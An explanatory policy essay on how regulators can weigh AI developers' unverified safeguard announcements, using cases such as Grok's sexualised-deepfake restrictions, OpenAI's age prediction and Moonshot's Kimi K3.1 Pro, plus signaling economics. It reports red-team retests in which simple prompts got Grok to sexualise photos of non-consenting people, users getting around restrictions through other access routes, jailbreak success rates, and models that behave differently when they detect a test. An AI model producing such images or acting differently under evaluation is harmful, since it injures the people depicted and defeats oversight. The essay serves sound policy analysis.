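# How regulators should weigh AI developers' unverified claims of new safeguards

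## Safeguard announcements and rulemaking

AI developers often announce new safeguards while a government is still deciding what to require of them. The announcement then becomes an argument for relaxing, delaying or dropping the planned rule, on the grounds that the developer has already dealt with the danger. Regulators have to decide how much weight to give this argument when nobody outside the company has checked whether the safeguard works.

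Suppose an agency proposes a rule requiring independent specialists to try to misuse any highly capable AI model before a company may release it. While the agency is still collecting comments, one company announces in a blog post that its new filter blocks almost all requests for help with hacking or biological weapons. Several legislators ask the agency why the outside tests are still needed. The company's claim may be entirely correct, but the agency has no evidence for it beyond the blog post.

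The example is invented but close to real events. White reported in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers* that in September 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives was weighing an AI safety bill and looking closely at possible third-party testing.

The company in the example is a developer, meaning a company that trains an AI model or substantially extends its capabilities. Its product is a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 as examples from March 2025, but newer models have long since surpassed both.

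The filter is a safeguard, which is a technical or organisational measure intended to prevent or limit harm from an AI system. Many documents also call this a "mitigation". The outside testing is a requirement, which is a legal duty on developers, whether in force or proposed. The developer's statement about its filter is an unverified claim because no independent party with enough access has checked it, though it may well be true. The legislators are asking for a relaxation, which means dropping, narrowing, delaying, suspending or not enforcing a requirement. Non-enforcement is the easiest kind to overlook because it needs no vote and often no public decision.

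### Kinds of safeguard

The main kinds of AI safeguard are these:

- Refusal training uses examples and ratings of a model's answers to teach the model to decline dangerous requests.
- Filters on inputs and outputs are separate programs that scan what a user types and what the model produces, and block what looks harmful.
- Monitoring of use searches for signs of misuse after release, so that the developer can step in or close an account.
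- Access limits restrict who may use a model, or some of its abilities, for instance by age or by membership of a vetted group.
- Security of model weights protects the numerical parameters that determine a model's outputs, since a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters.
- Internal approval procedures make a release wait until designated staff have reviewed the test results.

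Outsiders can check some safeguards far more easily than others. Anyone with an account can test a filter by trying to get a forbidden answer, but hardly anyone outside the company can tell whether an approval procedure has ever stopped a release.

Developers usually combine several safeguards so that one may catch what another misses, an approach that *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls defence-in-depth. The report also covers "prompt injection", in which an attacker writes inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards. Developers' own figures for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025 showed a falling success rate for such attacks, but attackers who had ten tries still succeeded about half the time. Those models are old by now and the rates may have fallen further, but the figures show that a single safeguard can be real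 and improving and still fail often. An announcement about one safeguard also doesn't show how well the full set works.

### Where an announcement can change a rule

Rulemaking, in the broad sense that takes in legislatures as well as agencies, gives an announcement several openings.

In September 2026, US senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary request proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to an aide and a lobbyist cited in Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A developer that announces a safeguard while the wording is still unsettled offers lawmakers a ready-made definition of "reasonable steps." Developers also propose legislation. Anthropic's draft, which Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) described in October, would let the government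 block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Whether a model poses such a risk depends partly on how well its safeguards hold, so claims about safeguards would come up each time the government considered using the power.

The drafters then hold a consultation, publishing a text and inviting comments. The California report went through a similar process, with a draft in March 2025 and a final text in June, after outside feedback. In between, Anthropic announced that it had added safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Bommasani and colleagues cited the announcement in the final text as evidence that the risk of AI-assisted weapons had grown. Someone else could have cited it to argue that developers were already handling the problem.

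By the time of a legislative vote, an argument may need to persuade very few people. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported that a Republican objection was enough to block an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner. A governor can also stop a bill that has passed, as Gavin Newsom did when he vetoed California's frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in September 2024.

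Many laws take effect months or years after they pass. By mid-2025, for example, California had passed a law that would require digital watermarks, which help identify AI-generated content, starting in 2026. The delay gives companies time to comply, but also to argue that their own measures justify a later date.

Once a law applies, officials choose which cases to pursue, and a company under investigation can cite a new safeguard as a reason to drop the case or accept a smaller settlement. The last stage is review, which some laws require. American regulators, for example, re-evaluate approved pesticides so that they can change the conditions of use as the science changes. A safeguard that has been running for some years by the time of review may have a record that regulators can examine, which it lacked when it was announced.

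### Why announcements cluster at these moments

OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (16 September 2025) announced that the company was working on a system to estimate whether users of its chatbot, ChatGPT, are under 18 and to send minors to a version with stricter rules. OpenAI also promised parental controls by the end of the month. The announcement came just before a Senate hearing on harm from chatbots, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI announces special ChatGPT for teenagers ahead of Senate hearing*. Earlier that month, California's attorney general had opened an investigation into OpenAI after two parents said that their child had died by suicide following interactions with ChatGPT.

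OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced the start of the age prediction rollout on 20 January, four months after its September announcement. This suggests that the earlier announcement was more than public relations. Political pressure probably sped up the work and may have caused it. OpenAI wrote that it had spent the two weeks before the September announcement expanding its conversations with experts, advocacy groups and policymakers. Such pressure is supposed to produce improvements, and when it does, they will tend to appear close to the hearings and deadlines that prompted them.

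Companies also want credit for what they have done, and a hearing is when legislators and reporters are paying attention. Legislators have often asked to hear from the companies. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee that was weighing the testing bill, said Congress could not work out its approach without members of the industry, White reported.

A less comfortable reason is that a promise can forestall a law. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that the Speaker of the House pledged "steady hands" but no legislation on 29 September 2026, the day leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It is hard to say whether the accord held back a law that Congress would otherwise have passed. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists Anthropic among the signatories,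 and within three weeks of the signing the company was offering lawmakers its own bill.

Regulators rarely need to settle which motive a company had, because motive doesn't determine how well a safeguard works. A company that only wants to head off a law may still build a good filter.

### The information gap

To judge the filter, a regulator needs to know how often it fails and in which cases. The developer usually knows much more about this than the regulator does. In its September announcement, OpenAI conceded that even the most advanced systems "will sometimes struggle to predict age", but it gave no error rate. The Decoder, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, later wrote that the system had misclassified roughly 12 percent of minors as adults, out of about 100 million underage users a week.

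Either side could cite that number. A system that recognises close to nine minors in ten is a large gain over one that accepts whatever age a user types in. Yet if the rate held across the whole base, about 12 million minors would get the adult version. Anyone deciding whether age prediction could replace a legal requirement would want to know the rate first, and the announcement did not include it. The system was unfinished in September, so OpenAI may not have had the rate then.

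The gap is common among major developers. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which 14 major developers averaged 47% for disclosing information about risks and 31% for disclosing information about mitigations. Outside researchers could supply only part of the missing information, because many companies' terms of service prohibited safety research and exposed the people who did it to bans or legal action.

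Developers can also be sincere and well informed by the standards of the field, yet wrong about their safeguards. Bengio and colleagues point to important gaps in the evidence on how safeguards perform in real use, in part because companies build and release models too fast for anyone to evaluate the safeguards under realistic conditions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that it has also become more common for models to tell a test from real use, so a developer's own tests can miss dangerous behaviour.

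In the invented case, if the agency drops outside testing because of the filter, it gives up its best way of finding out whether the filter works, and so whether dropping the tests was a mistake.

### Trust but verify

The California report is the fullest official treatment of this problem in the United States. In September 2024, the month of his veto, Governor Newsom requested it from three senior figures at Stanford, the University of California, Berkeley, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The report takes no position on any particular bill. It recommends a general approach of "trust but verify," in which governments draw on developers' knowledge of their technology and independent parties can confirm developers' claims about it.

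The argument rests partly on history, with tobacco as the main example. By the 1950s several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. Bommasani and colleagues recount that in 1954 cigarette manufacturers paid for public statements stressing the link's uncertainty, while research they privately funded confirmed it. Federal regulation began in 1966 with a one-line warning on packets that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied for that line and against stronger warnings, including a skull and crossbones that a South Dakota bill would have required. Much of the companies' own evidence came out only through lawsuits, which ended in a 1998 settlement that cost them an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years.

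Good evidence was public for much of this time, but the companies still obscured it. The California report concludes that transparency is necessary but not sufficient, and that industry claims need independent validation. It adds that verification can also help developers, since a company with sound practices could prove that it has them and might face less liability.

The paper that makes the comparison says explicitly that it does not attribute the tobacco companies' motives to AI companies. AI developers have also published warnings about their own models, whereas tobacco companies denied a danger. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI said its models were close to giving novices real help with known biological threats. But in both industries, the company holds most of the evidence and has a financial interest in how others interpret it. That is reason enough to want someone else to review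 the evidence, whatever one thinks of the people involved.

### Two errors

A regulator who has to act on an unverified claim can err by relaxing a requirement because of a safeguard that later fails, or by keeping a costly requirement that a working safeguard has made unnecessary.

Bengio and colleagues describe a closely related "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Their dilemma mostly concerns when to introduce a rule, but the same uncertainty arises when someone proposes to relax one.

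The second error matters because needless testing costs money and can hold up products that would benefit people. It also burdens small firms the most, and the California report warns against burdensome requirements that protect established companies from new ones. Guthrie was worried about national competitiveness. White reported him as saying that any rules must let US companies keep advancing AI, and that Congress should do nothing to "handcuff our country".

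When a safeguard fails badly, there may be an incident, with victims and an inquiry. The effects of a needless rule, such as a product released a year late or a start-up never founded, are much harder to see. Officials who expect blame only for visible failures may therefore keep rules too long, while legislators who hear mainly from developers may regulate too little. An agency can repeal a needless rule once it sees the evidence, though it cannot give back the time and money already lost. But some of the harms that frontier AI rules aim to prevent, such as a biological attack, would be irreversible.

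## What must be true before an announced safeguard can replace a rule

In the invented case, the legislators go straight from "the company has added a filter" to "the agency can drop the outside tests". The step looks short because it leaves most of the argument unstated. In full, the argument needs five premises:

1. The safeguard is in operation.
2. It covers every product, and every route to the model, that the rule would cover.
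3. It works against realistic users, including determined ones.
4. It will stay in place.
5. What the rule would still add is worth less than the rule costs.

All five premises must be true. A regulator who gave each an 80% chance, and treated them as independent, would put the chance that all five are true at about 33%. The real figure would usually be higher because the premises are linked: a company that tests its filter carefully has probably also switched it on everywhere. But strong evidence for one premise, typically a good test score, does not establish the other four.

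### Evidence for and against each premise

The easiest condition to check is that the safeguard is in operation. A safeguard fails this condition if the company has announced only a plan or a pilot, or has switched it on for only some users. OpenAI's age prediction, for example, was still a plan in September 2025. A company can show the regulator records from the live system, and an official can open an account and try any safeguard that is visible to users.

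A safeguard's coverage is inadequate if users can avoid it by even one route. Developers often offer a model through an app, a website, other companies' software and special versions for large customers, and they may keep older models on sale. Good evidence of full coverage would be a complete list of these routes, which the regulator compares with the wording of the rule and then spot-checks. A rule also usually binds a whole industry, but one developer's filter doesn't affect its competitors' models.

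A safeguard can run everywhere and still not work. In the International AI Safety Report's figures, an attacker given ten tries gets through about half the time. If the tries are independent, each one fails about 93% of the time. A developer could therefore truthfully announce that its safeguard stopped 93% of attacks, even though an attacker who tried ten times would have an even chance of getting through. To show that a safeguard works, testers need realistic skill, time and numbers of attempts. They also need to write prompts that the developer has not seen, and to report failure rates instead of selected examples.

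No test of today's product can show that the safeguard will stay in place. The premise that it will stay is false if the company can loosen a threshold, switch the filter off to save money or release its next model without one, and nobody outside would notice. Repeated checks, a legal duty to report changes and a design that makes the safeguard hard to remove would support the premise. The rule itself may also help keep the safeguard in place. If a company built its filter because a law was coming, dropping the law takes away one reason to maintain it.

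Developers' best arguments often concern the premise about costs. Suppose, for illustration, that outside tests cost $3 million per model, that misuse would cause $50 million of expected harm without any safeguard, and that the tests would prevent half of the harm that gets past the developer's filter. If the filter stops 90% of the harm, $5 million remains and the tests would prevent $2.5 million of it, which is less than they cost, so the agency should drop them. If the filter stops 80%, $10 million remains and the tests would prevent $5 million of it, so they are worth keeping. The decision can therefore depend on a failure rate that only the company knows. To support the premise, a developer would have to show its real compliance costs and an independent estimate of the harm that still gets past the filter. The premise fails if the rule has other benefits, such as outside tests that also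 reveal dangers unrelated to the filter.

### Grok and the restrictions of January 2026

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. People can use it on its own website or on Musk's social network X, where a public Grok account also replies to posts. In late 2025 and early 2026, users gave Grok photographs of real people, including children, and had it undress them or put them in sexual poses. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of resulting child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

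xAI first limited image generation to paying users. Indonesia blocked Grok anyway on 10 January and Malaysia did so a day later. The Philippines also imposed a block that month. Ng and Tarigan (2026), in *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*, reported that Indonesian officials' initial findings pointed to a lack of effective safeguards. The Malaysian regulator said its block would last until effective safeguards were in place.

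On 14 January, X said it had taken measures to stop "the Grok account" from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, Kapoor reported in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (2026). It had also blocked users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear through the Grok account and "in Grok in X", but only where such images are illegal. Both measures concerned Grok on X, so a regulator checking what they covered would have asked about Grok's own website.

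Malaysia restored access to Grok nearly two weeks after blocking it. According to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026), the regulator cited "confirmation" that the platform had implemented additional security measures, but did not say what they were. In January, the regulator had required effective safeguards. It may have tested the new measures privately, but the only reason it gave for lifting the block was that they were in place.

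Indonesia followed on 1 February, after X sent the government a written commitment. Alexander Sabar, a senior ministry official, called it "the basis for evaluation, not the end of the supervision process". Werner (2026) reports in *Indonesia Restores Grok Access Under Strict Oversight After X Commits to Compliance* that X promised stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, revised internal policies and procedures for responding to incidents. The ministry said it would keep testing whether these measures worked and could block Grok again if they did not.

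Indonesia's decision was better reasoned, because the government treated the company's letter as a list of things to check and kept a sanction ready in case the safeguards lapsed. It still restored access before finishing the checks. That meant taking a limited risk on X's word, but a longer block would have continued to keep people from using Grok for ordinary purposes.

### The Reuters retest

Journalists soon ran their own check. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* appeared on 3 February, and the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives the details. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain, six men and three women, uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked Grok to show the subjects in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They gave Grok invented cover stories in which the person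 was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not consented.

| Dates | Prompts | Sexualised images produced | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the 45 cases from the first batch, the reporters had warned Grok that the subject was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had said they would use the image to degrade the person. Grok described a request as inappropriate only seven times. Other failed attempts produced no response, an error message or a picture of somebody else.

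The lower rate in the second batch may reflect a change at xAI, but samples this small could produce such a difference by chance. X and xAI did not respond when the reporters asked what had changed.

The reporters' prompts took no skill to write. They were in plain English and volunteered the facts that should have led to a refusal. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Alphabet's Gemini and Meta's Llama declined the same or nearly the same prompts every time, so a working safeguard was feasible. The comparison also supports part of the developers' case, since a new rule on such images would have prevented little harm at those three companies. But if a legislature had treated them as typical and dropped the rule, it would have had no rule to apply to xAI.

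The reporters found that Grok's public account on X no longer produced the earlier flood of sexualised images. X's claim was largely true of that account, which was the part of Grok that most people could see. But the chatbot, which people use in private, kept producing such images.

The first batch of the retest began on the day X announced its restrictions, so they may not have fully taken effect yet. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so the results don't show how Grok would have handled those requests. They also don't show what users in Malaysia or Indonesia could generate, because X said its settings varied by country.

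### Later checks and investigations

Desmarais, in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, describes a similar finding from the non-profit AI Forensics, which analysed 2,000 user conversations from 19 January. Most of the content depicted nudity or sexual activity, and users could get around the restrictions through Grok's website or its image tool, Grok Imagine. A day later, Grok refused a journalist's test prompt and replied that users could not "reliably generate naked or half-naked images". The second Reuters batch came a week after that, so the single refusal and the chatbot's description of its own limits were weak evidence.

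Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes still accessible on Grok.com in June. Some may have predated the restrictions, and hosting old images is a different failure from generating new ones. But guides to getting around the restrictions were also circulating openly. SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in a filing for its stock market listing.

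The official investigations have been slow. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened one in January, and by October it was moving to decide whether X had met its legal duties, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported. Ofcom found that some users who had not verified their age could still reach pornography on X. After X changed its systems, Ofcom narrowed its investigation to other matters. This relaxation was more defensible than Malaysia's because Ofcom had found a specific fault, obtained a fix and continued to monitor the age checks.

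The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January, and it was still pending in early December. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X has filed under EU law assessed Grok. She argues that X should have included Grok, which comes in three variants, because it is either part of X's service or a closely related system. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". A new EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect the week she wrote, though she doubts that adding rules is better than enforcing existing ones.

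### Kimi K3.1 Pro

X's restrictions left ways to get around them. The claim that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI made in October 2026 may be entirely accurate, but it would not by itself justify a lighter rule.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of the company's Kimi K3. Moonshot had noticed that the extra training also unintentionally made the model better at breaking into software. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the company then removed security-related material from two stages of training while keeping general coding tasks, and measured the effect by testing the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing.

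A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of these tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Their predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, as Constantin reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The safeguard reduced a gain of about 57 percentage points by fewer than ten. Moonshot's claim that it cut the model's hacking skills is true relative to the version it chose not to release, but the released version still solved more than twice as many of the tasks as the model the public already had.

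A regulator deciding whether the public needs protection should care more about the rise from 33% to 81%, since people will use the released model, not the one Moonshot held back. Moonshot prefers to compare K3.1 Pro with other available models. It says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test. If attackers already have something as good, another such model adds less danger. This is a serious argument, but all the figures come from Moonshot's internal test, and developers of closed models can watch for misuse and shut accounts.

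About a week before the announcement, China had proposed export controls on AI tools for generating malware and finding software flaws, and the draft was still open for comment when the announcement came, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). There is no sign that Moonshot asked for lighter treatment, but a company in its position could easily do so.

Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights by 4 November, and publication makes it much harder to argue that the safeguard will stay in place. Users can't simply switch the safeguard off, because Moonshot changed the training data instead of adding a separate filter, so the effect is part of the weights. But anyone with the files and enough computing power can train the model further, including on the kind of material that Moonshot removed. AsiaOne notes that once copies have spread, a developer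 has less ability to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards. Moonshot also can't recall downloaded copies, so even a sincere promise to maintain the safeguard would not bind the people who have them.

Refusals may not make up the difference. British and American government testers examined the older Kimi K3, and NIST, the US standards agency, reported that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. K3's limited skill probably gave more protection than its refusals, and K3.1 Pro is far more skilled by Moonshot's own measure.

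Publishing the weights makes a model easier to check, because independent groups can then measure how well the released version hacks. They still can't confirm that removing the data made a difference of 9.5 points, because they would also need the unfiltered version.

### Abstraction errors

X's and Moonshot's announcements can both lead people to judge a whole by one of its parts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "abstraction error". An examiner may be right about the component they examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. The paper is about audits, but announcements are at least as prone to this error because the company chooses which component to announce. The paper describes four ways this error happens.

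Portfolio blindness means judging a company by its most visible or best-behaved product. Developers run many versions of their models at once, including previews for partners, versions adapted for individual customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Anyone who looked only at Grok's public account in late January would have made this mistake.

Configuration drift occurs when a system's settings change after a test. The same model can become more dangerous if the developer loosens a filter's threshold, gives the model a new tool or sends some users' requests to a different model. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse when those conditions change. If a regulator relaxes a rule because of a test result, the rule would need to return to full force when that result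 lapses.

Parts that are safe on their own can also be unsafe together. A model that refuses a harmful request in one chat may still help a user who spreads the task over several chats, or may do the harmful work when other software links many small steps together. Conversely, a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk behind strong controls, so a developer can fairly object when a regulator tests only the model and ignores the controls.

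The last mismatch is between product security and internal security. A company may protect its public service with logins, usage limits and abuse monitoring but leave the stored weights or training systems much more exposed. Those protections do nothing once a thief has the weights. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen.

They conclude that auditors should examine the company as a whole, and they propose assurance levels to show how far each audit's findings can be trusted. This is expensive, and not every rule requires it. A regulator considering a narrow rule on editing photographs of real people could learn most of what it needs by testing each way users can reach the image tool. For a rule against catastrophic misuse, it would also need to know who could steal the model's weights.

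## How much an unverified statement counts as evidence

A regulator usually sees a developer's announcement long before any audit or retest is finished. The announcement is evidence that the safeguard works only to the extent that a developer with a working safeguard is more likely to make it than a developer with a failing one. If both would make the same announcement, it gives the regulator no reason to change its view of the safeguard.

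Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, formally defined news about a product as neutral if it is equally likely whatever the product's quality, and good if it is more likely when quality is higher. Most safeguard announcements are probably good news in this sense, but only slightly.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. It is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. To update a belief, a regulator multiplies the odds that the safeguard works (the probability that it works divided by the probability that it fails) by this ratio.

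This example adds invented figures to the invented case of the agency and the filter. Before the announcement, the agency thinks the filter is as likely to work as to fail. Developers announce a working filter 95% of the time. They announce a failing one 80% of the time, mostly because they don't know it fails. An announcement is therefore 95/80, or about 1.19, times as likely if the filter works, which raises the agency's estimate that it works from 50% to about 54%.

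If an independent test passes 90% of working filters and 15% of failing ones, a working filter is six times as likely to pass as a failing one. A single pass is therefore much stronger evidence that the filter works than the developer's announcement.

| Evidence so far | Likelihood ratio | Odds that the filter works | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Announcement | 1.19 | 1.19 to 1 | 54% |
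| First independent test passed | 6 | 7.1 to 1 | 88% |
| Second independent test passed | 6 | 42.8 to 1 | 98% |

The test's strength as evidence depends on a failing filter having only a 15% chance of passing. If the developer could run the test ten times and report only the best result, a failing filter would pass at least once about 80% of the time, assuming the runs are independent. The ratio would fall to about 1.25, hardly better than the announcement's. Drug regulators face the same problem when companies publish only their successful trials.

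The weight of an announcement also depends on its content. Regulators learned more from OpenAI's admission that age prediction would sometimes be wrong than they would have from a general assurance, because companies rarely volunteer weaknesses they don't have.

### When to relax

How sure the agency needs to be that the filter works depends on the cost of the rule and the harm the rule would prevent if the filter failed. The agency should relax the rule if the probability of failure multiplied by that harm is less than the cost. For example, if the rule costs $20 million and would prevent $200 million of harm, the chance of failure must be below 10%, so the agency needs to be more than 90% sure that the filter works.

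One passed test is not enough to justify relaxing the rule, because it leaves a 12% chance of failure and about $25 million of expected harm, which is more than the rule costs. After a second pass, the expected harm drops to under $5 million and the agency should relax the rule.

The announcement alone would rarely change the decision. For a rule that costs $20 million, raising the probability that the safeguard works from 50% to 54% matters only if the harm is between $40 million and about $44 million. If the harm is smaller, the agency should have dropped the rule before the announcement, and if it is larger, the agency should keep the rule.

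This calculation assumes that the rule would prevent all the harm from a failing filter and that a working filter leaves no harm to prevent. If the rule would stop only half the harm, the agency would need to be just over 80% sure that the filter works, and one passed test would be enough. If even a working filter lets some attacks through, the agency needs more certainty. The calculation also assumes that a wrong decision is final. An agency that could quickly restore the rule could relax it sooner, provided that the harm in the meantime was reversible.

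The second test must also be independent of the first. If both teams try the same kinds of prompt, an ineffective filter that passes the first test will often pass the second. If it does so 60% of the time instead of 15%, two passes leave the agency about 91% confident that the filter works, barely above the threshold.

### When another test is worth its price

A test is worth running only if its result could change the decision. In the example, a single test after the announcement has no value if no second test can follow, because even a pass leaves the agency below 90%.

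Once the filter has passed the first test, the agency should be willing to pay up to $12.5 million for a second. Without a second test, the agency would keep the rule, at a cost of $20 million. The test lowers the expected cost to about $7.5 million, because there is an 81% chance that the filter passes and the agency can relax the rule and accept a small risk. If the filter fails, the agency keeps the rule. A third test, after two passes, would be worth only about $1.5 million.

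Before any testing has been done, then, it makes sense to plan one test, and a second only if the safeguard passes, provided each test costs less than about $4.5 million. That cost should include any delay to the product, which may cost a developer much more than the testers' fee. On this basis, developers can fairly argue against open-ended testing, because after two passes the next test may cost more than it could save.

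### Cheap talk

The 95% and 80% in the example are assumptions about how companies behave. Economists have studied what determines such figures, beginning with cheap talk, their term for statements that cost nothing to make.

In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine a job applicant who knows her own ability and an employer who doesn't. If able people enjoy the demanding job and less able people find it stressful, the applicant has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and performance is hard to monitor, she wants it whatever her ability. She would claim high ability either way, so her claim is worthless as evidence. The same is true of a developer's claim that its filter works, if the developer wants a lighter rule whether or not it does.

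*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a better-informed side reporting to a listener whose interests only partly match its own. The informed side can give only a coarse report, and in the most informative outcome the listener does better the closer the two sides' interests are. Suppose a filter's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The developer wants the regulator to think the filter is 10 points better than it is, but no more, because it would have to answer for a filter that fell far short. An exact figure isn't credible, because the developer would inflate it.

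The developer can, however, credibly say whether the quality is above or below 30. The regulator will take "below" to mean 15 on average and "above" to mean 65. A developer at exactly 30 would like the regulator to believe 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it has no reason to prefer either word. A developer below 30 does better with "below", because "above" would exaggerate the quality by too much. If the developer wants to exaggerate by 25 points or more, even this statement is no longer credible, and the regulator learns nothing from it.

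A company that makes a false announcement usually risks some consequence, such as a lawsuit or an embarrassing retest. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) studied senders who face larger penalties the further they stray from the truth. In his model, nearly everyone still exaggerates, because the listener expects it and would underrate anyone who told the truth. The listener can learn from modest claims by discounting them, but the best senders and some who are not quite as good all make the same top claims. If the model fits AI developers, a regulator can learn little by comparing two companies that both claim near-perfect filters.

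An unverified statement also counts for more when the developer has a reputation to protect. *The Confidence Game* (2026) cites a 1985 result by Sobel that a sender may communicate more honestly over repeated dealings to build credibility. Frontier developers have this incentive because they deal with the same officials year after year. The incentive is weakest when a single relaxation of the rules is worth more to a company than its long-term credibility.

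### Costly signals

If a claim is easy to make whether or not it's true, a company might prove its quality by doing something expensive instead. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows when this works. In its example, some workers produce 1 unit and others 2, and employers can't tell them apart. The less productive workers need twice as much money and effort to get the same amount of education, which makes nobody more productive.

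Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The education raises pay by 1. It costs less productive workers 1.5, so they don't get it, and more productive workers 0.75, so they do. Employers can then tell the two groups apart. Any threshold between 1 and 2 would have the same effect.

The signal in the example works because it costs the better workers less. Spending alone is weak evidence, since a large safety budget or a handsome report costs a developer about the same whether or not its filter works. A public bounty for breaking the filter costs the developer more if the filter fails. Suppose a developer offers $100,000 for each new way around its filter. If the filter works and outsiders find ten ways, the developer pays $1 million. If it fails and they find 300, the developer pays $30 million. If a lighter rule is worth $20 million to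 the company, only a developer with a working filter gains by making the offer.

With $1 billion at stake, however, a developer with a bad filter would make the offer too, whether it knew the filter was bad or sincerely believed it was good. The offer would then be no evidence that the filter is good, though the bounty claims would soon expose the problem if the regulator could see them.

Regulators also lack the feedback that employers get in Spence's model, where an employer learns how productive a worker is after hiring and corrects its beliefs about what education shows. An agency may wait years without seeing the kind of attack that the filter should stop, and so never learn that it has misread a signal.

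### Silence as evidence

With the invented figures, silence is much stronger evidence than an announcement. If 95% of developers with working filters announce them and 80% of those without them make the same announcement, then 5% and 20% stay silent. Silence therefore has a likelihood ratio of one quarter, which lowers the agency's estimate that a developer has a working filter from 50% to 20%.

Grossman (1981) took this reasoning to its limit in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. A seller offers a closed box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller may keep quiet or make a vague statement but can't lie. A buyer who hears "at least six apples" should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. A buyer who hears nothing should conclude that the box is empty. Knowing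 this, the seller states the true number. Milgrom obtained a similar result and suggested that such models could apply to a regulated firm trying to influence a regulator. If the regulator can detect that the firm is withholding information, the regulator's best response is "extreme skepticism", and the firm should then disclose everything.

The argument works only if buyers can easily check the statement afterwards. Anyone can count apples, but Grossman points out that a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world" isn't detailed enough to verify easily. Neither is a company's claim of "industry-leading protection". An outsider could, however, check a company's report of how many of 2,000 specified prompts got past its filter.

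Silence can also have innocent causes. According to course slides from Duke University (2025), it need not mean the worst news if disclosure has drawbacks or if the manager may have no information to give. Both exceptions are common in AI. A list of prompts that defeat a filter would help attackers, and a developer may not yet have measured the filter's failure rate. Good performers sometimes keep quiet too. Bond and Zeng (2018) cite a study in which the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings, while somewhat lower-rated ones disclosed theirs to stand out from those below them.

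A regulator can remove most of these excuses by defining a figure and privately asking the company what it is and whether the company has ever measured it. If the company then refuses to answer, the regulator learns much more than it would from a gap in a blog post.

Grossman found that a warranty can take the place of disclosure when quality is hard to verify. A buyer can't easily judge how well a car was built but can see when it breaks down, so a full warranty against breakdowns protects the buyer, and a partial one is a reason for suspicion. An AI developer could similarly promise compensation each time an age check fails. This approach suits frequent failures that investigators can trace, but not a biological attack, where the damage could exceed anything the company could pay.

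### What it costs to bluff

An easy test encourages developers to put forward weak filters, which lowers the agency's starting probability from the 50% assumed so far. If developers put forward four filters that don't work for every one that does, the starting probability is 20%, and an announcement plus one passed test raises the probability that a filter works to only 64%, instead of 88%.

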